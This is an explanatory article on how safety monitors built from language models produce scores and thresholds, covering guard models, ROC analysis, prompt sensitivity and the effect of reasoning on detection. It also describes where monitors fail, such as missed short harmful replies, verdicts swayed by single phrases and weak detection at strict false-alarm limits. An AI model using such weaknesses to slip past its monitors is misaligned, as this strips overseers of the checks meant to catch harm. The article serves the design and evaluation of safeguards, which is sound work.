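# Scores, thresholds and abstention in AI monitors built from language models

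## What is an AI monitor, and what does its threshold decide?

An AI monitor is a system that examines an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those that may be harmful. Developers add monitors to chatbots because training alone does not make a model refuse every dangerous request. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) notes that models with safety training remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that training. A monitor separately checks the request before the chatbot reads it, or the reply before the user does, and the product can then block the message or show a warning.

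Many monitors are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". That word is based on a number, which is higher for more suspicious cases. The threshold is the cut-off on that number, and it determines how many attacks the monitor catches and how many harmless requests it stops.

For example, Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Claude Fable, a chatbot model it offers to the general public, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The checks cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If a check fires on a question about virology, the system passes the question to a less capable model and displays a notice. A block can come before the reply begins or partway through it.

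Such checks sometimes flag harmless requests and sometimes miss harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. By contrast, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier (another word for this kind of check) that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

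A drop of 85% could come from a higher threshold, which lets through more harmful and harmless content alike, or from a monitor that has become better at telling the two apart. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its classifier should catch and then retrained it, so a change in threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

### The probabilities behind a verdict

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

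A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to act as a monitor by writing a verdict. Its input contains a description of the task, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation to judge and an instruction to begin the answer with "safe" or "unsafe". *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard labels the question "safe" and the reply "unsafe", and adds the code for criminal planning to the second verdict.

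Before giving its verdict, the guard assigns one probability to "safe" and another to "unsafe", and it normally outputs only the more likely word. Suppose one request gets 0.55 for "safe" and 0.45 for "unsafe", and another gets 0.999 and 0.001. The guard outputs "safe" for both, although the first request's probabilities were close. The score preserves this difference because it is the probability of "unsafe", rescaled so that the probabilities of the two labels sum to one.

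The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor flags. A guard that writes the more likely of two words has a threshold of 0.5 when their probabilities sum to one, even if nobody chose that threshold, because the more likely word is the one with a probability above 0.5. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) states this rule explicitly, counting a reply as safe if the evaluating model gives "safe" a higher probability than "unsafe", and as unsafe otherwise. The rule does not account for how bad it would be to miss an unsafe reply or to flag a safe one.

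Monitors that read a reply while the chatbot is still writing it need more than a single threshold. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a probability of harm at every token. A single threshold would flag a reply for any isolated spike, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores would miss a harmful reply only a few words long. HaloGuard therefore flags a reply when one token scores above a high threshold or two in a row score above a lower one, and the flag stays on for the rest of the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* adds that very short harmful replies are rare in most test sets, so a monitor can miss them and still score well overall.

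A score can also be high for a poor reason. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an experiment that revealed prompts to four guard models gradually, from left to right, and tracked the probability of "unsafe". The phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the verdict, and changing the phrase's position in the prompt could flip it. A different threshold would not fix that, because the fault is in how the guard scores the text.

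### Ten cases and three thresholds

Two rates describe a threshold's effect. The detection rate, which papers often call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Each threshold produces one pair of these rates, called an operating point.

For example, a monitor might score ten requests. The four attacks score 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10. The six benign requests score 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

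| Threshold | Attacks caught | Detection rate | Benign requests flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The usual default of 0.5 is a bad choice here, because a threshold of 0.7 catches the same two attacks without flagging the benign request that scored 0.60. Choosing between 0.7 and 0.25 is harder. The lower threshold catches one more attack but blocks two more innocent users, so the choice depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a blocked user. The attack that scored 0.10 is hardly worth trying to catch, since that would mean flagging half of the benign requests.

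The default threshold has the same weakness in real monitors. Inan and colleagues compared their monitor, Llama Guard, with several older moderation tools, and in one comparison they set every threshold to 0.5. OpenAI's moderation tool then caught only 25% of the harmful test prompts, while Llama Guard caught 86%. Yet 87% of the OpenAI tool's flags were correct (this share is the precision), which suggests that 0.5 was far too high a threshold for it.

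The paper also reports precision averaged over every possible detection rate, which supports that reading. OpenAI's tool scored 0.764 on the same prompts. Even if its precision had been perfect up to a detection rate of 25%, it must have averaged at least 68% over the rest of the range. A lower threshold would have caught many more harmful prompts, with most of the flags still correct on average. Much of the gap between 25% and 86% therefore comes from the threshold. Llama Guard still scores higher on this measure, at 0.945, though on data labelled under its own policy.

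### The ROC curve

An ROC curve plots a monitor's performance at every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from the radar engineers who developed the curve during the Second World War.

With a threshold above 0.95, the monitor flags none of the ten requests, and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold drops past each score, an attack moves the curve up by a quarter and a benign request moves it right by a sixth. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.80 move it halfway up the left edge, to the operating point for a threshold of 0.7. The benign request at 0.60 then moves it one step right, to the operating point for a threshold of 0.5. After that the curve goes up once (0.40), right twice (0.30 and 0.20) and up once more (0.10), reaching the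 top with half of the benign requests flagged. The last three benign requests move it along the top edge to the right-hand corner.

The curve of a monitor that guessed at random would tend to follow the diagonal from corner to corner. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up the left edge and then across the top. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is about 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. An easier way to interpret the AUROC is as the chance that a randomly picked attack scores higher than a randomly picked benign case, counting a tie as half.

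The ten cases make 24 pairs of one attack and one benign request. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.80 each outscore all six benign requests, the one at 0.40 outscores five, and the one at 0.10 outscores three. The attack therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, or 0.83, which equals the area under the steps.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives no information about where to set the threshold. If all ten scores are halved, the AUROC is still 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 no longer catches any attacks. The AUROC also includes parts of the curve where the monitor would be unusable, such as where it blocks half of all harmless requests. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses the probability of the "unsafe" token as each guard's score and compares guards at thresholds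 that give each a false positive rate of 1%.

### One verdict for every user

Guard models in their present form date from December 2023, when Meta released Llama Guard. Before then, developers could screen chatbots with tools built for moderating online comments. Inan and colleagues objected that those tools did not distinguish the user's messages from the chatbot's, enforced a fixed policy, ran on small models and were available only as a remote service. Llama Guard, their alternative, was a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, trained further on labelled prompts and replies, that took its policy from the prompt. Many others followed. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 openly available models, including ones from Google, NVIDIA, IBM and Alibaba.

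Meta's model card for Llama Guard explains how to turn the probability of the first token into an "unsafe" score, to which users can apply their own threshold. Software built on such models does not always provide this score. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper for the third version that returns the written verdict and the violated categories but leaves the score field empty. Everyone who relies on the verdict alone gets the same operating point, whether they run a children's homework helper or a forum for security researchers.

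Comparing two guards also becomes hard. Harsh and colleagues scored each model by its own verdicts on 79,331 texts. Qwen Guard, from Alibaba, caught 84% of the harmful texts and Llama Guard 4 caught 33%, but their precision figures imply that Qwen Guard also flagged about 46% of the benign texts, against 11% for Llama Guard 4. We can't tell from these figures alone whether Qwen Guard is better at separating harmful texts from benign ones or just has a lower threshold for flagging.

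Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the benchmark counted as unsafe. If it counts as safe instead, the detection rate falls to 47% and the implied false positive rate to about 7%. At that setting Qwen Guard beats Llama Guard on both rates. The labels allow only these two settings, so an operator who could tolerate false alarms on 20% of benign texts can't choose a setting between them.

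These false positive rates need some caution, because the labels used to calculate them also depend on a default threshold of 0.5. All the benign texts come from a collection that already had toxicity scores from an older moderation tool, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a text harmful if its score exceeded 0.5, which they call the standard midpoint. When they moved that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the precision of Qwen Guard's verdicts fell from 97% to 34%, though the verdicts had not changed. They justify 0.5 by saying that F1, a combined measure of precision and detection rate, peaks there, but in their results it peaks at 0.4 for all five models they show.

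*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing the threshold can adapt a guard to different content policies. Platforms differ in what they allow. X, for example, permits labelled adult content that some Reddit communities forbid. Ding and colleagues had people grade 4,000 prompts and replies by severity, and defined a strict, a moderate and a loose policy. They then took guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe" and tuned a separate threshold for each policy. Performance still varied widely between policies. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. They conclude that thresholds cannot make a guard trained on two labels behave consistently across policies.

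That is plausible, since training on "safe" and "unsafe" labels does little to teach a model to rank a grave case above a mild one. But part of the drop may come from using F1 as the measure. Half of the benchmark counts as harmful under the strict policy and only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 falls when harmful cases become rarer. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both settings would have an F1 of 0.84 in the strict setting and 0.76 in the loose one.

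## How is a score read from the probabilities of the label words?

A guard model's score comes from the position in its output where the verdict belongs. The operator assembles the prompt exactly as the guard expects it, including any markers that open the guard's answer. The model processes this text once and produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw number, positive or negative, and a higher logit means a more likely token. The operator uses only the logits of the two label tokens.

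To turn logits into probabilities, a language model uses a function called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides each value by the total over the whole vocabulary. The score uses the same function, except that the total covers only the label tokens. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", then:

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

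Suppose "unsafe" has a logit of 2.0 and "safe" has a logit of 3.5. Then e^2.0 is 7.39, e^3.5 is 33.12, and the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 33.12), or 0.18. The guard outputs "safe" because that label has the higher logit, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.15 flags the same request.

Only the difference between the logits matters. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^u gives:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s))

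Logits of 12.0 and 13.5 therefore also give 0.18. The difference u − s is the log-odds of the score p, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and here it is −1.5. A threshold can be stated on either scale. A score of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.15 to about −1.73. Both scales lead to the same decisions, but log-odds are easier to work with near the extremes. Differences of 8 and 12 give scores of 0.9997 and 0.999994, which both round to 1.00, so an operator who may later want a very high threshold should store the difference.

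Token probabilities work as well as logits, because softmax divides both labels' exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels out in the ratio between the labels. Some services return neither token probabilities nor logits.

An operator can easily read the wrong token, because many models have separate tokens for "safe", "Safe" and "safe" with a space in front. The operator needs the one that the guard writes. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked for the letter U or S instead of a word, and checked that each was a single token in all seven models they tested.

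### Probability on other words

Rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to words that are not labels. Suppose a guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.30 and "unsafe" 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over the rest of its vocabulary. Its score is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. A guard that gives "safe" 0.75 and "unsafe" 0.25 has the same score, even though all of its probability is on the labels and the first guard was more likely to write something else, perhaps a refusal or the start of an explanation.

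Before rescaling, the label probabilities sum to 0.40 for the first guard and 1.00 for the second, so this total distinguishes the two cases. Anyone who publishes or relies on scores should report it as well. Recording it takes almost no extra work, and a low value usually means that the prompt is badly set up or that the operator is reading the wrong token.

The total probability of the label words can fall well below one. In tests by Weng and colleagues, the total, averaged over inputs and prompts, ranged from 1.000 for one Qwen model to 0.588 for a Llama model on one of the two benchmarks. The Llama model put about 40% of its probability on other tokens, although every prompt told it to begin with U or S. These were general-purpose models, but a guard trained to begin with one of two labels should have a total close to one.

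It is less clear whether the total helps to find individual mistakes. Weng and colleagues sorted inputs by how much the total changed when they reworded the prompt. The inputs with the largest changes had more mistakes than those with the smallest in only 7 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, which is no better than chance.

When the two labels have a low total probability, the choice of formula also matters a great deal. Chu and colleagues compute the score from the written token alone, using its probability if it is "unsafe" and one minus its probability if it is "safe". This agrees with the rescaled score when the two labels sum to one. In the example with 0.30 on "safe" and 0.10 on "unsafe", the guard writes "safe" as long as no other single word is more likely, and the score is 1 − 0.30, or 0.70. The formula counts all the probability on other words as evidence of harm, so a threshold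 of 0.5 would flag a request that the guard labelled safe. The error is probably small for the Llama Guard models that Chu and colleagues study, because they are built to begin with one of the two labels, but the formula is risky for a general-purpose model.

### Labels of several tokens

Some labels take more than one token. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives the general rule. It multiplies the probabilities of each label's tokens, each computed with the label's earlier tokens already in place, then rescales the products so that they sum to one over the labels. When every label is a single token, this is the formula above.

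For example, a guard that answers "harmful" or "not harmful" might give "harmful" a probability of 0.20 and "not" a probability of 0.50. After "not", it gives "harmful" 0.60, with most of the remainder on "safe". The label "not harmful" then has a probability of 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.30, and the score is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30), or 0.40. Comparing only the first tokens would give 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or 0.29, because it counts "not safe" as a benign verdict.

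Multiplication puts long labels at a disadvantage, because each extra token adds another factor below one. One can instead average the logarithms of the token probabilities rather than add them. In the example, "not harmful" then counts as the square root of 0.30, or 0.55, and the score drops to 0.27. This removes the effect of length, but the result no longer reflects how likely the guard is to write each label. It is simpler to choose labels that are single tokens.

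The labels can also be numbers. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes prompting a guard to grade how malicious a request is and reading the logits of the number tokens. With more than two labels, the operator has to decide how to combine their probabilities into a score. One simple way is to average the grades, weighted by their probabilities. If grades 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average grade is 1.7.

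A further problem with ordered labels is that ordinary training treats them as pieces of text, without marking the two extremes as further apart than two neighbours. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a guard that judges images and conversations using five labels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core". The researchers trained a small extra component that places each case on a single scale of risk, estimates the chance that the case lies above each of four cut-points, and converts the result into a continuous score.

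The meaning of that score depends on where the labels came from. For requests and replies, Wang and colleagues derived the five levels from the verdicts of three older guards. All three guards agreed on cases in the outer levels and disagreed on cases in the middle ones. A high score therefore predicts that the guards would agree a case is unsafe, which may differ from how severe the harm would be. The order of the levels matches human judgement fairly well. When annotators compared cases from different levels, they picked the higher level as riskier 71% of the time and the lower one about 11% of the time, and the rest were ties.

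### Verdicts that name categories

Llama Guard and similar models also output the category of harm, for example "unsafe" followed by the codes S1 and S3. A separate score for each category would let a platform set a lower threshold for content about child abuse than for insults. These scores are harder to compute because a category can appear at different places in the answer, or only in answers that the model could have generated but didn't.

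Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compare three ways to estimate it:

- **Conditional probability** is the probability of the category's token at the point where the guard wrote it, given everything written before.
- **Joint probability** multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer up to and including that one.
- **Marginal probability** adds up the probabilities of all possible answers that contain the category.

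The conditional, joint and marginal probabilities of a category can differ widely. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6. After "unsafe", it lists S1 first with probability 0.7 and S3 first with probability 0.3. After S1, it adds S3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise stops. After S3, it always stops. If the guard outputs "unsafe", S1, S3, the conditional probability of S3 is 0.6, and the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.25. The marginal probability also includes the answer that lists S3 alone, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, so the total is about 0.43. The marginal probability is the chance that S3 appears in an answer drawn at random from the guard, which is closest to what an operator wants to know.

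There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so Praharaj and Kasundra search only the likely ones. At each step, the search keeps the most probable tokens until they cover, for example, 99% of the probability. It drops any path whose probability falls below one in ten million and stops at a maximum length. Llama Guard splits the code "S1" into "S" and "1", and for the conditional estimate they use the probability of the last piece in place of the whole code's probability.

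They found no public test set that matched Llama Guard's categories, so they generated their own, with about 2,300 texts, each written to violate at least two or three categories. Three language models labelled the texts, and they kept a text only if at least two models agreed with its intended labels. They also used BeaverTails, an existing collection of prompts and replies. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over categories.

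| Model | Test set | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Synthetic | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Synthetic | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Synthetic | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BeaverTails | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

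The marginal estimate is best in every row, and the other two are almost the same. This is probably because the conditional and joint estimates only cover categories that the guard wrote down, so they can lower the score of a named category but cannot recover one that the guard left out. The F1 figures fit this explanation. For both Llama Guard models, F1 with the conditional estimate equals F1 for the written verdict to three decimals. The marginal estimate raises F1 for Llama Guard 3 from 0.701 to 0.768 on the synthetic texts and from 0.418 to 0.449 on BeaverTails.

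The search that produces these gains runs the guard along many paths for every text, and Praharaj and Kasundra warn that this may be too slow for real-time use. Their synthetic dataset also contains no benign texts, so it tests whether a guard can name a harm more than whether it can detect one. The score from the first token is still the natural choice for deciding whether to flag a text.

### A guard that answers a question

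Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, built a guard that answers "yes" or "no" to a question written by the operator, so it isn't tied to a list learned in training, as guards that use category codes are. The prompt has one field for the context and how strict to be, one for the question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and one for the text or image to judge. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the default threshold is 0.5.

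Shieldstral computes only the logits of these two tokens, so an operator who wants the total label probability has to compute the other logits as well. The operator must also keep track of which answer means harm, because about 30% of the question phrasings in the image training data are reversed. If the question is whether an image is safe from violence, for example, a high probability of "yes" indicates that it is safe.

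To teach the model to answer the specific question asked, Calvi and colleagues paired the same text with different questions. One training text urges someone to set a place on fire while people are asleep inside. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category that doesn't cover the text. The training set has about 54 million samples, with the wording of instructions and questions drawn at random from pools of paraphrases.

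Shieldstral, a guard with three billion parameters, was tested on 52 narrow categories designed separately from its training categories. For each question, the test includes a text that matches it and a text from a related category, so a guard that said "yes" to anything harmful would do badly. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, reached 94.1%, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On standard text benchmarks the two tied at 84.9%. Most of Shieldstral's ability to handle new policies came from its training data. On a validation set of the same kind, the base model never answered "yes", and a version trained on public datasets alone reached 61.1%.

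Ding and colleagues found that moving a threshold failed to adapt guards to stricter or looser policies. An operator of Shieldstral can instead rewrite the policy itself, which is a promising answer to that problem. However, a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for two different questions, so each question may need its own threshold. The test used one fixed, hand-written question per category, so it didn't measure how much the score would change if two operators phrased the same question differently.

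### When only the wording changes

Weng and colleagues measured this effect in seven other models, all general-purpose and able to accept both images and text. They wrote 15 prompts for the same decision, with the same labels in the same position. Some prompts allow only the label, while others allow a short explanation after it. They ran every prompt on 2,037 images from UnsafeBench and 4,031 image-question pairs from HoliSafe-Bench.

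The scores varied widely between prompts. The standard deviation of an input's 15 scores (roughly their typical distance from the average) was between 0.16 and 0.30 when averaged over inputs, depending on the model and benchmark. With a standard deviation of 0.2, one prompt could easily give 0.3 and another 0.7. Prompts with the same output rules accounted for 87% of the variance, so permission to add an explanation was not the main cause. The "unsafe" probabilities were already unstable before rescaling.

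The models were wrong most often on inputs with unstable scores. On HoliSafe-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate, averaged over the prompts, was 15% for the tenth of inputs with the most stable scores and 53% for the tenth with the least stable.

None of the seven models is a dedicated guard. A guard trained with a single fixed template could well be steadier, at least on that template. But dedicated moderation is probably also sensitive to wording. Weng and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Hu of language models used as moderators, in which paraphrasing the policy changed false alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

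The first remedy they tested was to average the scores from several prompts, which requires no labelled data. They judged the result by the negative log-likelihood, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the correct label. A score of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.69, while a score that gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6. The average of all 15 prompts had a lower penalty than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations, even though they picked that best prompt using the test labels. Averaging three prompts achieved about 60% of the improvement, and averaging seven achieved about 83%.

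Averaging the scores worked much better than averaging the log-odds, probably because one extreme log-odds value can outweigh all the others. If three prompts give scores of 0.9999, 0.2 and 0.2, the average score is 0.47, but averaging the log-odds and converting back to a score gives 0.90.

The second remedy is to use labelled examples. Weng and colleagues used 8,109 labelled images from UnsafeBench to choose one prompt and a function that corrects its scores. On new images from the same benchmark, this method had an average penalty of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the uncorrected average of 15 prompts, and needed only one query per image. On HoliSafe-Bench, the penalty was 0.68 for the corrected single prompt, 0.65 for a corrected average of all 15 prompts, and 0.74 for the uncorrected average, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

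A better probability is not necessarily a better basis for a threshold. Thresholds were also set on the UnsafeBench training data to allow a false positive rate of at most 5%. On new UnsafeBench images, the average of 15 prompts detected 29.7% of the unsafe inputs, and a single prompt chosen for its detection rate detected about as many (30.7%). A prompt chosen for its low penalty detected only 17.2%. For two of the models, choosing by penalty had selected a prompt that ranked inputs worse than random guessing would. That prompt made many errors, but its penalty was lower because the errors were less confident. On HoliSafe-Bench, the same thresholds led to average false positive rates of 16% to 20%, whichever method produced the scores.

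These results suggest that an operator with labelled data should choose the prompt with the highest detection rate at an acceptable false positive rate, and then keep it fixed. Because the prompt is as much a part of the monitor as the model is, the threshold needs to be checked again after even a small edit, such as a clearer definition of a category.

### Scoring the text under each label

All the methods so far start with the text and ask how likely each label is. *Safety Reconstructed* introduces a monitor called LLaDA-Guard that works in the other direction. It assumes each label in turn and measures how likely the text is under that assumption. Its score is a difference of two log-likelihoods:

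score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive value means that "unsafe" explains the text better. When LLaDA-Guard judges a chatbot's reply, the user's prompt stays visible as context and only the reply counts as the text.

LLaDA-Guard compares how probable a request's words are under the labels "unsafe" and "safe". It can do this because it is a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. To score a request of 20 tokens, it places the label "unsafe" next to the request, hides 15% of the tokens (three of them), and computes the probability of the hidden tokens. It then does the same with the label "safe". Suppose the log-probabilities of the three hidden tokens add up to −4.2 under "unsafe" and −4.5 under "safe". Scaled up to all 20 tokens, these sums become −28 and −30, a difference of 2. By default, the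 monitor does this for three random choices of hidden tokens and averages the results.

The difference works like the gap between two logits, so the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns it into a probability, here 0.88. This conversion assumes that harmful and benign texts are equally common.

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the verdict on a user's request equal the log-likelihood difference plus a constant that depends on how common harmful requests are. With perfect estimates, the two approaches would rank requests in the same order. For a reply, the added term varies with how suspicious the user's prompt is. A score read from the verdict word includes this term, but LLaDA-Guard's score does not.

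*Safety Reconstructed* attached the same 250 safe replies once to harmless prompts and once to harmful ones, and had several guards classify the reply. With harmful prompts, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It rose by less than one point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which read a verdict word and use separate templates for prompts and replies. A better template can therefore solve this problem without a new kind of model.

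The two approaches also reward different things in training. A guard that learns to predict one verdict word can succeed by picking up on a few telling phrases, such as the "credit card details" that affected the four guards in the earlier experiment. LLaDA-Guard's training requires it to account for words throughout the text. To measure the benefit, the researchers also read LLaDA-Guard's score from the verdict word. Across five test sets, comparing the explanations did better by about 3 points in average precision over all detection rates and about 4 points in F1. This probably overstates the advantage, because training had prepared the model to compare explanations but not to predict a verdict word.

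LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1 of the guards at the default threshold, at 84.9% compared with 82.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard, and its scores were also closer to true frequencies. But Qwen3Guard had higher average precision, which is measured over all thresholds, at 94.1% compared with 92.7%. Some of LLaDA-Guard's lead in F1 therefore seems to come from a default threshold that suits it better.

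LLaDA-Guard also needs more computation than an ordinary guard. With two labels and three sets of hidden tokens, it evaluates each text six times instead of once. Because it chooses the hidden tokens at random, it could flag a text near the threshold on one run but not the next, unless the operator fixes the random choices in advance.

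## What happens to the score when the monitor reasons first or states its confidence in words?

Most of the guards described so far write their verdict immediately. Many newer ones first write out their reasoning, which can run from one sentence to several pages, and then write "safe" or "unsafe". The operator can still compute a score from the probabilities of the two labels at the end, using the same formula, but that score behaves very differently.

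### How the reasoning settles the verdict

A language model bases each token's probability on all the preceding text, including its own output. Suppose a guard's reasoning ends with "so the user is clearly planning a burglary". The word "safe" would contradict that sentence, so almost all the probability goes to "unsafe", however doubtful the case looked at the start. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes this effect in AI judges that fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field. The reasoning commits the judge to a verdict and the verdict token only copies it, so the token's probabilities can't show whether another verdict was ever a serious candidate.

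The doubt hasn't disappeared, but it now lies in which argument the guard happens to write. The overall probability of an "unsafe" verdict is an average over every reasoning text r that the guard could produce:

P(unsafe) = Σ P(r) × P(unsafe | r)

Suppose a guard reasons about a borderline request before scoring it. In 30% of the possible reasoning texts, it concludes that the request is harmful and gives a score of 0.99. In the other 70%, it gives a score of 0.01. The average is 0.30, but a guard that reasons only once gives either 0.99 or 0.01, so its score doesn't show that the case was close.

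*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models that grade other models' answers. When the grading models wrote out their reasoning first, they often concentrated their probability on fewer grades. Removing the reasoning often improved the grading.

### Ties that rescaling cannot undo

Polarisation is the crowding of nearly all scores at zero or one. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, point out that it needs a different remedy from overconfidence, with which it is easily confused. An overconfident guard's scores are too extreme. For example, perhaps only 80% of the cases it scores at 0.99 are harmful. If its scores still rank cases correctly, a correction such as temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by the same number, can bring them closer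 to the actual rates of harm.

A polarised guard might give 1.00 both to a request for a bomb recipe and to a novelist's question about poisons. Any correction formula turns equal scores into equal scores, so the two requests stay tied. The guard may still score most attacks at one end and most benign requests at the other, but it no longer ranks requests at the same end. Müller and colleagues conclude that a polarised model has lost all ability to discriminate, which is too strong a claim for a guard that still separates most attacks from most benign requests.

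This loss matters most to operators who can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1.00 to 880 of 1,000 attacks and to 70 of 1,000 benign requests. A threshold of 1.00 produces a detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 7%. An operator who can accept only 1% false positives can't raise the threshold any further. Flagging one in seven of the tied cases at random would meet the limit, but the detection rate would drop to about 13%.

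Storing log-odds separates scores that tie only because of rounding, but this helps only if the cases with higher log-odds are more likely to be harmful.

### Higher accuracy, lower detection

The most thorough test of this problem is *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which ran the same kinds of models with and without reasoning on two tasks. In safety detection, the model judged whether a prompt or a reply was safe, using nine sets of test results. In hallucination detection, it read a question, a reference text and an answer, and judged whether the text supported the answer.

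They tested general-purpose Llama and Qwen models, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1), and models fine-tuned for one of the tasks. For safety, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 128,000 examples with written reasoning. For hallucinations, they used the existing Lynx detectors. They switched off reasoning in models that reason by default by inserting an empty reasoning section. With reasoning on or off, they then supplied the opening of the verdict field and computed the score from the two labels.

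The table gives averages over the test sets, in per cent. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, and detection is the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Detection, no reasoning | Detection, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
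| K2-Think | Safety | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Safety | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| Lynx 8B | Hallucination | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning usually raised accuracy but always lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate. The general-purpose models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, lost 2 to 18 percentage points of detection on the safety tests. The gap narrows as the operator accepts more false alarms. For the fine-tuned safety classifier, detection at a 5% false positive rate was 62.6% without reasoning and 46.0% with it. Lynx 8B did slightly better with reasoning at 5% and clearly better at 15%.

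Accuracy and detection can move in opposite directions because they depend on different mistakes. In one comparison, a Llama model without reasoning wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts at a threshold of 0.5. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453, which is a large improvement. But detection at a strict threshold depends on how high the remaining false alarms score, because the threshold has to be above nearly all of them. After reasoning, many of them score as high as real attacks.

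Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens within a single case. They cut the reasoning off after each token, asked the model for its verdict at that point and recorded the score. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average over many false alarms rose in the same way, for several models and both tasks. However, the researchers picked cases that ended with a wrong flag, and the score will tend to rise in such cases. So the averages show that reasoning can turn a doubtful case into a confident error, but not that it favours "unsafe" in general.

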